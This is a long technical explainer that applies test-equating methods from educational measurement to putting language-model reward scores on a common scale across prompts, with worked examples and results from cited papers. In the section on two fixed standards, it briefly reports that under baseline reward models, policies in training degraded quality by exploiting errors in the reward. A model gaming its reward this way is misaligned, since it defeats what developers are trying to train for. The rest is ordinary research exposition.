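When two tests don't meet the requirements for equating, it may still be possible to link them for a narrower purpose. The table combines the categories of Holland, Moses and the National Research Council, who draw some of the boundaries differently.

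| Link | Typical situation | What a user can say |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | One construct, but unequal reliability, such as a short and a long form | Both scores estimate the same skill, one with a larger margin of error |
| Vertical scaling | Similar constructs at different levels of difficulty, such as tests for successive school grades | A student has progressed, on a scale that depends on how the agency built it |
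| Concordance | Similar constructs and uses, but different specifications | These two scores have the same standing in the population studied |
| Battery scaling | Different constructs, with one population taking all the tests | This person stands higher on one test than on the other, relative to that population |
| Projection | Any two related tests, with a group of people who took both | People like these who score x on one test can be expected to average y on the other |
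| Moderation | Different tests taken by different groups | The scores are roughly comparable, if the anchor or the judges are right |

Holland uses *calibration* as in the table, but other writers use it for vertical scaling or for fitting item response models, so Moses avoids the word. For an outcome reward model, calibration means something else, namely whether the model's probabilities of correctness are accurate.

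A college that knows the SAT well can use a concordance to set a corresponding cutoff for the ACT. Holland describes one that used data from more than 100,000 people who had taken both exams. The concordance doesn't make the exams interchangeable, and a college has less reason to trust it if its applicants differ widely from that group.

Battery scaling supports statements about a test taker's relative strengths. In the 1990s the makers of the SAT redefined its verbal and mathematical scales so that both had the same distribution among a group of students tested in 1990. A student with a higher mathematical score could then conclude that they had done better, relative to that group, in mathematics than in the verbal section. Holland points out that using the two scales to convert a mathematical score into a verbal one would still be meaningless.

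Moderation is the weakest form of linking. *Statistical moderation* adjusts score distributions, often with the help of a common measure such as a district-wide exam. *Social moderation* relies on judgment. For example, experts may decide which performance on each test counts as "proficient." The National Research Council cites a study that used both methods to link the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills to NAEP. Among fourth graders who took both tests, agreement between the classifications was low to moderate. At the advanced level, the two tests classified at least two thirds of students differently.

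### Which links could prompts support?

To apply these categories to reward scores, we can treat each prompt as a test with one question and each policy as a test taker. The policy's result is its average score over many responses to the prompt. A single response can't be the test taker because it answers only one prompt, while a policy can answer any number of them.

Two mathematics problems with the same checker measure at least similar constructs, and the conditions are the same if every model has the same instructions and token limit. But a single problem is a poor measure of mathematical ability, because a model may know the trick for that problem and not for the next. Sampling more responses makes the average on that problem more precise, but it doesn't make the problem more representative of mathematics. Moses raises the same difficulty for exams with only a few essay questions, which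 tend to have low reliability and to cover too little of the subject for their scores to be interchangeable.

Sets of problems do better. Suppose that models' scores on any two problems in the family have the same variance and a correlation of r. The correlation between their average scores on two separate sets of n problems is then

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If r is 0.2, scores on two sets of 26 problems correlate at 0.87, and scores on two sets of 100 correlate at 0.96. A developer could therefore come close to equating two large sets built to the same specifications, much as with two forms of an exam. For two single problems, a developer could use projection to predict how a model that solves one will do on the other, though not very accurately. If one set is much harder by design, the task is closer to vertical scaling.

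Developers often want to compare individual responses instead of policies. One option is to align the scores of one policy's responses across prompts. A developer can then say that two responses are each better than 80 percent of what the policy produces on its prompt. As in battery scaling, this describes relative standing, so the two responses could still differ greatly in quality.

Task families such as proofs and poems measure different constructs, so they fail the first requirement whatever formula is used. If the same models attempt both, battery scaling can show that a model ranks higher in proofs than in poems, and projection can predict a model's average on poems from its average on proofs. With social moderation, a panel could decide which poem score is worth as much as a correct proof, but that equivalence would rest on the panel's judgment.

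These limits matter when a developer filters data. If the developer aligns the score distributions of two task families, such as proofs and poems, and applies one cutoff, the same share of each family passes, even if most of the proofs are excellent and most of the poems are bad.

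## Data collection designs and what they become for language models

Linear and equipercentile alignment both require the distributions of X and Y scores in one population. Testing agencies often have only one group's scores on X and another group's scores on Y, so they can't tell whether lower scores on one form come from a harder form or a weaker group.

Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of a 40-question test whose mean rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with a new form each year. The change in the mean is a sum of two unknowns:

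change in mean = change in the group's ability + change in the form's easiness.

The extra 3 points could come from an easier form, from better students, or from students who are 8 points better taking a form that is 5 points harder.

Giving every group the same average hides differences in ability between groups. Kolen imagines a program that tests in February and August and converts each month's scores to a mean of 50. If the August group is stronger, the same performance earns a higher converted score in February, so anyone who knows this has reason to take the test then. The program also can't detect progress, because every group averages 50 however much it has learned.

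A *data collection design* is a plan for who answers which questions. A good design supplies the information needed to separate ability from difficulty.

### Designs without an anchor

In the *single-group* design, the same people take both forms. Their ability is the same on each, so any difference between the mean scores comes from the forms. If a group averages 72 on one 100-question form and 77 on another, the second is 5 points easier on average. Moses points out that this design also lets the agency calculate the correlation between the forms and so check whether they measure the same construct reliably.

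The drawbacks are that testing takes twice as long and that the order of the forms can matter. Fatigue makes the second form look harder, and practice makes it look easier.

The *counterbalanced* design controls for the effect of order by having half the people take X first and the other half take Y first. Suppose Y is 5 points easier, and fatigue lowers everyone's score by 2 points on whichever form they take second. Y then looks 3 points easier to the people who take it second and 7 points easier to those who take it first, and the average is the correct 5. This fails if the effect of order depends on which form comes first, for example if X teaches a method that helps with Y but Y teaches nothing that helps with X. The agency can then use only the first form each person took, but this discards half the data.

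In the *randomly equivalent groups* design, each person takes one form, chosen at random. Agencies usually hand out the booklets alternately, so that neighbors in the same room get different forms. The design assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of ability, which is safe if the groups are large and the alternation works. It avoids fatigue and practice effects but needs many more people. If both forms have standard deviation σ and correlate at ρ, the standard error of the difference between their means is

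σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n) for a single group of n people, and
σ√(2/n) for two random groups of n people each.

If scores on the two forms correlate at 0.9, each random group must be ten times as large as the single group to give the same precision. The agency must also have both forms ready on the same day and keep them secure.

### Anchor tests

Many agencies can give only one test form per date, and the people tested in February may differ from those tested in August. In the *NEAT* design (nonequivalent groups with anchor test), both groups answer a common set of questions, the *anchor*. Moses traces this design to the SAT, which began anchor equating in 1941.

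Kolen gives an example with two 100-question forms that share 20 questions. Group A averages 72 on Form 1 and answers 65 percent of the common questions correctly. Group B averages 77 on Form 2 and answers 75 percent of the common questions correctly. Group B did 10 percentage points better on the common questions but only 5 points better on the whole test, which suggests that Form 2 is 5 points harder even though its average score was higher.

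Kolen warns that this reasoning is too simple. If a standard statistical method estimated that Group B would score only 4 points higher than Group A on either form, Form 2 would be one point easier, the opposite conclusion. The anchor shows that the groups differ, but using the gap on the anchor to estimate the gap on the forms requires a further assumption.

Anchors can be internal or external. An *internal* anchor's questions count toward the score and are mixed in with the other questions. They usually correlate better with the test, but the surrounding questions can affect how people answer them, so agencies keep them in similar positions on both forms. An *external* anchor is a separately timed section that doesn't count toward the score. This lets the agency publish all the scored questions afterward, as some American states require. But people who realize the section doesn't count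 may not try, so agencies disguise it and exclude anyone whose anchor score is inconsistent with their test score.

A long-standing recommendation, which Moses attributes to William Angoff, is that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or 20 percent of the test. Short anchors are unreliable. If scores on any two questions correlate at 0.2, scores on two sets of 20 correlate at 0.83, but two sets of five correlate at only 0.56.

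The anchor should also be a miniature of the whole test, with the same mix of content and a similar average difficulty. In Kolen's example, Group A gets 70 percent of Type I questions and 80 percent of Type II questions right, and Group B does the reverse. Both groups average 75 percent on a test with equal numbers of each type. But if three quarters of the anchor questions are Type I, Group A scores 72.5 percent on the anchor and Group B 77.5 percent. The testing agency would wrongly conclude that Group B is stronger and adjust the scores, even though the groups are equally able.

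Finally, agencies screen the anchor for *differential item functioning*, where a question is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. Kolen gives the example of medical licensing exams, where new discoveries can change how hard a question is or even which answer is correct. Such a question no longer provides a fixed point of comparison. Larger samples don't help, because they reduce random error but not systematic error.

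### Chaining and poststratification

*Chained* equating converts X to the anchor and then the anchor to Y. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, sets out the steps. With group P taking X and the anchor, and group Q taking Y and the anchor, the linear version is

a = μ_A,P + (σ_A,P/σ_X,P)(x − μ_X,P), then
y = μ_Y,Q + (σ_Y,Q/σ_A,Q)(a − μ_A,Q).

Suppose the two groups have these results:

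| Group | Own form, mean (SD) | Anchor, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| P | X: 0.60 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.20) |
| Q | Y: 0.55 (0.20) | 0.60 (0.20) |

A score of 0.70 on X is one standard deviation above group P's mean. In P, the anchor score one standard deviation above the mean is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. In group Q, an anchor score of 0.70 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.65 on Y.

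Without the anchor, we might standardize the scores within each group. One standard deviation above the mean on X would then become one standard deviation above the mean on Y, which is 0.75. This is 0.10 too high if the chained result is right, because standardizing treats the two groups as equally able, but Q is half a standard deviation better on the anchor.

Chaining assumes that the conversion from X to the anchor found in group P also holds in group Q, and that the conversion from the anchor to Y found in group Q also holds in group P. Neither assumption is testable with these data, because nobody in Q took X and nobody in P took Y.

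*Poststratification* instead estimates how each group would have done on the form it didn't take. It assumes that people with the same anchor score have the same distribution of X scores in both groups, and likewise for Y. The agency chooses a *synthetic population*, which is a weighted mixture of P and Q, and estimates the distribution of X in it as

Pr(x) = Σ Pr_P(x | a) [w_P Pr_P(a) + w_Q Pr_Q(a)],

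where the sum runs over anchor scores a, and w_P and w_Q are the groups' weights. It does the same for Y and then aligns the two distributions.

The *Tucker* method is a linear version that uses regression on the anchor. If the correlation between form and anchor is ρ in both groups, it converts 0.70 in the example to 0.75 − 0.10ρ, whatever weights the agency chooses. A perfect correlation gives 0.65, the same as chaining. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.67, and zero correlation gives 0.75, as if there were no anchor. The weaker the correlation, the less a gap on the anchor counts as evidence of a gap on the test.

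The *Levine* method instead assumes that form and anchor would correlate perfectly if neither had any measurement error. With Albano's formula for this method, 0.70 becomes 0.75 − 0.10/ρ, or 0.625 when ρ is 0.8. This agrees with a general result in *Linear equating models for the common-item nonequivalent-populations design* (Kolen and Brennan, 1987) that the Levine method gives more weight to group differences than the Tucker method does.

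The choice of method therefore matters when the groups differ and the anchor is imperfect. Moses reports a proof that chaining and poststratification agree if the anchor correlates perfectly with the forms or has the same distribution in both groups. When neither condition holds, studies have found that poststratification has smaller standard errors and chaining has less bias. Overall error is lower with poststratification when the groups are similar, and with chaining when they differ substantially. One explanation is that when the groups differ in ability, people with the same score on a noisy anchor also differ in ability on average, depending on their group, so poststratification corrects too little.

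Errors also build up as an agency links each new form to an earlier one. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT program linked each new form to four old forms so that one bad link would do less damage and be easier to spot.

### Models as examinees

Suppose that language models are again the examinees, with each prompt as a question and each set of prompts as a form.

The single-group design is much easier to use with language models than with people. If a model's parameters are frozen and each prompt starts a new conversation, answering one prompt has no effect on the next, so there are no fatigue or practice effects to counterbalance. Order can still matter for systems that keep a memory between tasks and for tests that put several questions in one conversation. Training on the prompts of one form has the same effect as practice, making that form easier for the model.

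Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used results from a public leaderboard on which every model had answered every question. To save computation, they split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions and estimated the properties of the questions in each subset separately, which gave each subset its own scale. Because the same models had answered every subset, they could then use the models as common examinees to put the subsets on one scale. This is *common-person linking*, in which the people rather than the questions connect the tests. A later section covers the item response models behind it.

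Random assignment is less attractive because developers rarely have enough models. With ten models in each group, the standard error of the difference between means is 0.45 standard deviations. If the same ten models answer both sets and their scores correlate at 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.14. Many models are also variants of the same few base models, so ten models may provide less information than ten independent examinees.

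The NEAT design is useful when developers can't run every model on every prompt, for example because a company has withdrawn an old model. It also applies to a single policy during training. Suppose the policy averages 0.60 on one batch of prompts and 0.55 on a later batch. The policy may have got worse, or the later prompts may be harder. The developer can find out by scoring the policy on the same anchor prompts both times. The anchor prompts should have the same mix of tasks as the batches and must be kept out of training, and the scorer must stay the same.

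Anchor prompts also need to suit the ability of the models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes an anchor set that includes a prompt only if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Prompts that every model nearly always passes, or every model nearly always fails, are of little use for measuring differences between models. A future model that is much stronger than the panel may pass almost every anchor prompt, which would make its ability hard to estimate. The paper proposes generating new prompts near the limit of that model's ability and linking them to the existing scale.

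Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, screened translated benchmarks for differential item functioning, with about 100 models as examinees. For anchors, they chose the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They used these to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then tested whether each remaining question was still unexpectedly hard or easy in translation. They concluded that the instability in difficulty comes from particular questions rather than whole languages. For 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, the standard deviation of a problem's difficulty rank across languages averaged 48.5 places and ranged from 2.8 to 91.8.

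If translation into Swahili made every problem harder by the same amount, the problems' ranks would stay the same, so anchors chosen by rank would not reveal the change. The analysis would attribute the lower scores to the models being weaker in Swahili. Anchors can reveal questions that behave differently from the anchor questions, but not a change that affects all the anchor questions equally.

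### Responses as examinees

The designs above compare models, but filtering data and computing advantages require scores for individual responses. We could instead treat each response as an examinee and each prompt as a form. The basic obstacle is that a response answers only one prompt.

This rules out the single-group and counterbalanced designs, except in unusual cases where one response answers both prompts. Random assignment doesn't work either, because the policy writes each response for a particular prompt. We can sample responses to both prompts from the same policy, but it may be better at one than the other. If we standardize the scores on each prompt, we are in the same position as Kolen's program, with prompts in place of test dates.

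A NEAT design would need a measure that applies to the responses to both prompts, such as length or a fluency score. Moses discusses similar *weak anchors* in education, where agencies use background information about the test takers when tests have no questions in common. This can be better than assuming that the groups are equal, but errors remain to the extent that the background information fails to correlate with the test or to account for the differences between groups. A wrong proof can be as fluent as a correct one, so fluency would be a poor anchor for comparing proofs with poems. Another option is to score a reference response to every prompt, as discussed in the next section.

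A response answers only one prompt, but any number of scorers can score it. The single-group design therefore works if we treat scorers rather than prompts as the forms. Testing agencies do this when essay graders may be stricter in one year than in another. In *trend scoring*, graders from both years score the same essays, and the agency uses the results to align the two years' scores. A developer who replaces one judge model with another can likewise have both score the same responses.

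This corrects for differences between scorers but not between prompts. If the old and new judges both score every poem half a point too high, the conversion leaves that error in place.

### Common examinees and different qualities

Having the same examinees on two tests doesn't make the tests measure the same thing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, rely on common examinees to compare four qualities of language models: anti-sycophancy, which means not giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Two judge models mark each response as passing or failing each item in a rubric. For each quality separately, Wang and colleagues fit the model

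log-odds of a pass = θ − γ − δ − φ,

where θ is the quality of a given model's response to a given question, γ is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of the rubric item and φ is the difficulty of the question. They average each model's empathy and creativity into a "Peer" score, and its anti-sycophancy and trustworthiness into a "Dignity" score.

The qualities being averaged must be on a common scale. Wang and colleagues argue that all four qualities share one because the same models answer the same questions for the same judges. They call this common-person equating and conclude that no further linking is necessary.

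They have a single-group design, which rules out differences between groups of examinees. But equating also requires the tests to measure the same construct, and the four qualities are different constructs by definition, like the mathematical and verbal skills measured by the SAT.

The single-group design also lets us check whether two scores behave like forms of one test, which should have a strong positive correlation. Wang and colleagues report correlations of about −0.5 between several pairs of qualities. Across the five models they compare, the Peer and Dignity scores correlate at −0.89, and the two rankings are exact opposites. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but −0.89 is far below the 0.866 that Dorans proposed as a minimum even for a concordance. They found stronger correlations within the two pairs they average, so those averages are easier to defend than a comparison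 of all four qualities.

The paper's argument about the zero of each scale has a separate problem. The paper sets the average judge severity, rubric difficulty and question difficulty to zero for each quality, but each quality has its own rubric. If someone rewrote the empathy rubric so that the log-odds of every pass fell by 1, the average rubric difficulty would still be zero, and every θ for empathy would fall by 1 instead. A low empathy score could therefore mean a harsh rubric or unempathetic models, which is the ambiguity that data collection designs are meant to resolve.

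The unit is also uncertain. As Wang and colleagues point out, an increase of 1 in θ multiplies the odds of a pass by the same factor for every quality, but it need not represent the same amount of empathy as of creativity. In one of their comparisons, preference training raised a model's empathy by 0.80 and lowered its creativity by 1.32, so its Peer score fell by 0.26. The score would have risen if one unit of empathy counted as much as two units of creativity.

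Even within one quality, the statistical model can't fully separate how good a response is from how difficult its question is. Each language model has its own θ on each question, so we can add any number to φ for a question and to every language model's θ on that question without changing any probability. The data therefore can't determine this prompt offset, so a penalty on large parameter values sets it. The offsets cancel when Wang and colleagues average θ over all questions, because the question difficulties must sum to zero, but they remain in the scores for individual questions.

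The design could support battery scaling. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks highest of the five models on Peer and lowest on Dignity, and comparing ranks doesn't require a common unit. A developer could also standardize each quality's scores across a stated set of models and average them, but would have to choose how much weight to give each quality.

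## Anchoring rewards to reference responses and fixed standards

Unrelated prompts can't share a response the way two exam forms can share questions. A developer can instead give each prompt its own fixed reference point, such as a response from a frozen model, a refusal or a written standard, and measure the prompt's other scores relative to it. Whether this puts the prompts on a common scale depends on what the developer knows about the quality of each reference point.

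### What one or two anchors determine

Suppose an anchor response to prompt x has a known quality q₁ and the scorer gives it r₁. Under the model r = a(x)q + c(x), every other response to that prompt satisfies

r − r₁ = a(x)(q − q₁).

One anchor therefore removes the prompt offset but leaves the prompt unit. A second anchor, with a different known quality q₂ and a score of r₂, determines both:

a(x) = (r₂ − r₁)/(q₂ − q₁) and c(x) = r₁ − a(x)q₁.

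For example, suppose a refusal has quality 0 and an expert's answer has quality 1. On a programming prompt, the scorer gives the refusal 2 and the expert's answer 8, so a response that scores 5 has quality 0.5. On an essay prompt, it gives them 6 and 7, so a response with quality 0.5 would score 6.5.

If an anchor's true quality is δ higher than we think, every quality we calculate from it with the correct unit is δ too low. An error in the anchor's score also shifts every result for the prompt, which is one reason testing agencies prefer anchors of 20 or more questions. Two anchors of similar quality give an unreliable unit, because even a small scoring error is large compared with the gap between them.

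### Subtracting the reference policy's average

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, took their fixed point from a *reference policy*, a frozen model whose responses serve for comparison. They used the model they were about to train, sampled several responses to each training prompt, and scored them. During training, the reward for a new response was its score minus the mean of those reference scores. If m(x) is the reference policy's average quality on prompt x, this *contrastive reward* is approximately

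r − mean reference score = a(x)[q − m(x)].

Contrastive rewards remove the scorer's offset, but their zero now depends on the reference policy's quality. A response as good as the reference average m(x) gets zero on every prompt, whether that average is excellent or terrible. Zero therefore represents the same quality across prompts only if m(x) is the same for all of them, and each prompt's rewards are still in that prompt's own unit.

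The method improved training. Shen and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method with a second network that predicts rewards. GPT-4 judged the results, and human annotators decided the cases it could not settle. The contrastive version beat ordinary PPO on 58 percent of helpfulness prompts and lost on 35 percent. On harmlessness prompts, it won on 32.4 percent, lost on 14.7 percent, and tied on the rest.

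Shen and colleagues say the method has several benefits, including adjusting for task difficulty. But the mean reference score depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it changes neither the expected policy gradient nor the policy that maximizes the training objective. The gains more likely come from less noisy updates than from a fairer comparison between prompts. Subtracting the mean does change which responses are kept in filtering, and the next section covers experiments that measure the harm this does.

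A developer who writes prompts from templates could also learn one offset per template and subtract it from the scores on all of that template's prompts. This pools more data but removes only what those prompts have in common. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) illustrates the limitation with 512 prompts from a single template, which asks a model to complete a polite but firm sentence beginning "Thank you for your", followed by a word such as "bid". Each word led to a different reward scale under a Skywork reward model, so the paper standardized the rewards for each prompt using the mean and standard deviation of the reference model's rewards on that prompt. This method, linear alignment, removes the unit as well as the offset, but the results are comparable across prompts only if the quality of the reference model's responses has the same mean and spread on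 each prompt.

Even a separate offset for every prompt can be too simple. In demographic comparisons by Demir and colleagues, responses sampled for the version of a prompt describing a white person scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the version describing a black person. Responses sampled for the version describing a black person also scored higher under the version describing a white person, but by only 0.153. If the versions differed only by an offset, the two gaps would be equal. Demir and colleagues attribute the difference to a bonus for responses tailored to the prompt. If that bonus is the same size for both versions, the offset is 0.242 and the bonus is 0.089.

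### Measuring from a good reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. They use its logarithm as the reward:

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

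The logarithm follows from a common training objective, which is the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With u as the reward and β = 1, the multiplier is the probability that the response is good.

The transformed reward u rises almost in step with r when r is well below the reference score, and is nearly flat when r is well above it. If two responses are equally likely before training, and one beats the reference 99 percent of the time and the other 99.9 percent, training on raw Bradley–Terry scores would make the second about ten times as likely as the first. Training on the transformed reward would make it only 1.01 times as likely.

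Because of the curve, the level of the reference score affects training, whereas with contrastive rewards it does not. An extra point of score adds about 0.81 to u when a response starts two points below the reference and about 0.08 when it starts two points above. If the reference score for a prompt is too low, training gives little weight to improving responses to that prompt, even if they are still poor.

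For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. This implicitly assumes that a response at the 85th percentile is equally good on every prompt. But if the model solves one problem 5 percent of the time and another 95 percent of the time, that response is wrong on the first and right on the second.

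When they trained models to be both helpful and harmless, adding the transformed rewards worked better than adding the raw ones at every strength of the drift penalty. A sum of logarithms corresponds to a product of probabilities, so a response has to be good in both respects to score well. For instance, a response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 has the same total raw score as one with 0.45 and 0.99, but its product of probabilities is 1.8 times as large.

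### Percentiles among reference responses

A percentile uses the whole distribution of reference scores. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace the score of response y by the share of reference responses z that it beats, counting ties as half:

C(x, y) = P( r(x, z) < r(x, y) ) + ½ P( r(x, z) = r(x, y) ).

This is equipercentile alignment applied to each prompt separately, with the reference policy's responses as the population. C stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores on a prompt, so it removes the offset, the unit and any nonlinear distortion that preserves order. If there are no ties, the reference policy's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

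Percentiles have the same drawback as Kolen's imaginary testing program, which gave every month's students an average of 50. The reference policy averages 0.5 on every prompt, so percentiles can't show that it is better at one prompt than another. Percentiles from different prompts are comparable as measures of quality only if the quality of the reference policy's responses has the same distribution on every prompt.

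Balashankar and colleagues estimate C from 100 reference responses per prompt. A standard bound they cite gives 95 percent confidence that no percentile on a given prompt is off by more than 0.14. They also plotted scores against ranks for ten prompts and found that most plots departed from a straight line, by amounts that varied with the prompt. They call this miscalibration, but it does not by itself show that the scorer distorts the scale, because a perfect scorer would produce a similar curve if most responses were close to average quality.

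A policy's average percentile is its win rate against the reference policy, so training on C directly targets that win rate. On helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, training on C gave higher win rates than several competing methods for the same amount of drift. It performed about as well as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which standardizes scores within each prompt using responses sampled during training.

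Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, adopted percentiles for a different reason. Let π_ref be the reference policy and π* the policy that maximizes average reward R minus the drift penalty. Then

β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) = R(x, y) − β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt adds the same constant to β log Z(x), so this term absorbs the prompt offset. Direct preference optimization cancels it by subtracting one response from another. Estimating it from samples is hopeless in some cases: Matrenok and colleagues calculate that normally distributed rewards would require about 10⁴⁰ samples when β is 0.1. But if rewards are percentiles without ties, Z(x) equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) on every prompt, and training can use one response at a time. A given β also has a similar meaning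 in different domains, whatever the original units of the reward.

On LeetCode programming problems, their method raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9 to 32.7 percent, while direct preference optimization reached 30.2 percent. Some of their best chat experiments used only one reference response per prompt, which makes each estimated percentile either 0 or 1. Training can therefore succeed even with extremely coarse percentiles.

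With a pass/fail checker, two reasonable rules for counting ties scale the percentile differently across prompts. Suppose a share p of the reference responses passes. If ties count as half, a pass gets 1 − p/2 and a failure gets (1 − p)/2, so the gap is ½ on every prompt, and the percentile is half the contrastive reward plus ½. Matrenok and colleagues count ties as wins, which gives a pass 1 and a failure 1 − p. The gap is then p, so passing counts twice as much on a prompt where 60 percent of reference responses pass as on one where 30 percent do.

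### Counting wins against anchor responses

Some scorers are better at comparing responses than at grading them. A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads two responses, writes an explanation and names the better one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, turn its choices into a reward by comparing each new response with n anchor responses to the same prompt:

reward = α × (number of anchors beaten),

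where α is a scaling factor. Divided by αn, the reward estimates the response's percentile among the anchors, so it depends on the same assumption about the policy that wrote them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues sample the anchors from a frozen reference policy. Anchors from the policy in training would improve as it did, so a response of constant quality would beat fewer and fewer of them. Frozen anchors avoid this, but a much improved policy may beat them all, leaving no differences in reward to learn from.

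An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO scored 35.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, when the reward was the generative model's probability of preferring a response. The score rose to 39.4 percent when the reward counted wins against anchors, and to 41.3 percent when the generative model judged each pair eight times and the majority decided. Eight or 16 anchors were enough for substantial gains, while 256 brought no further improvement and sometimes a slight decline.

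Frozen anchors contributed less to these gains than the switch to rankings did. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested a version without anchors, which counts wins among the sampled responses themselves. It reached 38.7 percent without voting, and with a smaller reward model it did slightly better than the anchored version, at 36.4 against 35.8 percent. The experiment doesn't test whether win counts are comparable across prompts, because GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean count and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the zero point and unit the anchors supplied.

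### "I don't know" as a zero

An option with a known consequence can set the zero without a reference policy. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyzes a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If the probability of being correct is p, answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 50 percent when λ is 1 and 75 percent when λ is 3. On every prompt, a positive expected score means that answering is better than declining, given the stated penalty for an error. The meaning of zero therefore depends on how bad developers judge an error to be, and they can also express that judgment by changing the reward for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and treats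 the reward for "I don't know" as tunable. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 would raise the threshold from 50 to 75 percent.

*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed threshold of 50 percent treats all questions as equally difficult. It sets the reward for declining to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of the policy's attempts on that question that are correct. Declining then earns 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds. This may help a policy learn when to decline, but the objection seems mistaken where scales are concerned. Difficulty already affects the probability of a correct answer, while the threshold depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If the reward for declining varies with the policy's success rate, "I don't know" is no longer a fixed point on the scale.

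"I don't know" can also be a better response to some prompts than to others. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, penalizing the model for declining answerable questions and rewarding it for declining unanswerable ones. Without the penalty, accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply because the model declined too often. An anchor's quality can vary between prompts as long as the developer knows its quality on each one, which here requires knowing which questions have answers.

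A related method lets annotators reject every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model on these choices and fixes the reward of this outside option at zero. A positive reward then means the response is acceptable, which ordinary pairwise preferences can't show. But the paper assumes that annotators' standards vary with the prompt. If they accept lower quality in proofs than in birthday greetings, a barely acceptable proof and a barely acceptable greeting both get zero.

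### Two fixed standards

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two standards per response to determine a unit as well as a zero. In their model, annotators' opinions of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which can differ between responses. The probability that people prefer the first of two responses is

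Φ( (r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As in the noise model of Khorasani and colleagues, comparisons within prompts leave each prompt's offset and unit unknown, because adding a constant to every r on a prompt, or multiplying every r and s there by the same positive number, changes nothing.

Now suppose we also know how often people judge a response to be above a low standard τ₁ and a high standard τ₂. Call these probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(p₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(p₂). The model implies r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂, so

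s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With standards at 0 and 1, if 84 percent of people put a response above the low standard and 50 percent put it above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The response's spread s and mean r are then both 1. If only 16 percent put it above the high standard, z₂ is −1, and s and r are both 0.5. Two standards are therefore enough to identify each response's mean and spread, provided the standards mean the same thing on all prompts.

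Existing datasets rarely contain such judgments, so Fang and colleagues created them with an external scorer, either a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek model acting as a judge. They pooled the external scores of all responses and set the two standards at a low and a high quantile. This undermines the claim that the standards are absolute. If the external scorer adds a point to every poem, more poems meet both standards, and the new reward model learns the same offset. The demographic offsets that Demir and colleagues measured also came from a Skywork model.

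The anchored models were often more accurate. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they scored 80.4 percent on RewardBench when trained on one dataset and 83.8 percent when trained on another, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7 and 79.4 percent. On a second benchmark, the anchored models scored 58.2 and 61.4 percent, and the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3 and 60.9 percent. Using half of the anchor labels reduced accuracy only slightly. In PPO training, the anchored models also maintained quality better than two of the three baselines, with which quality soon declined as the policies exploited errors in the reward.

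These gains could come from the extra information in the external scorer's labels, which the baselines lacked, rather than from a better-defined scale. The benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they can't detect any offset between prompts that remains in the scores.

### Why the anchor's quality must be known

The difference between a reference policy and a fixed standard is clearest with a perfect scorer, whose scores equal the quality of the responses. Suppose the quality of the reference policy's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 5 on one prompt and 3 on another. Suppose also that a new response to each prompt has a quality of 5.

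| Method | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus the reference mean | 0 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid reward, measured from the 85th percentile | −1.34 | −0.32 |
| Percentile among reference responses | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Expected wins against 16 reference responses | 8 | 15.6 |
| Distance above a fixed standard of quality 4 | 1 | 1 |

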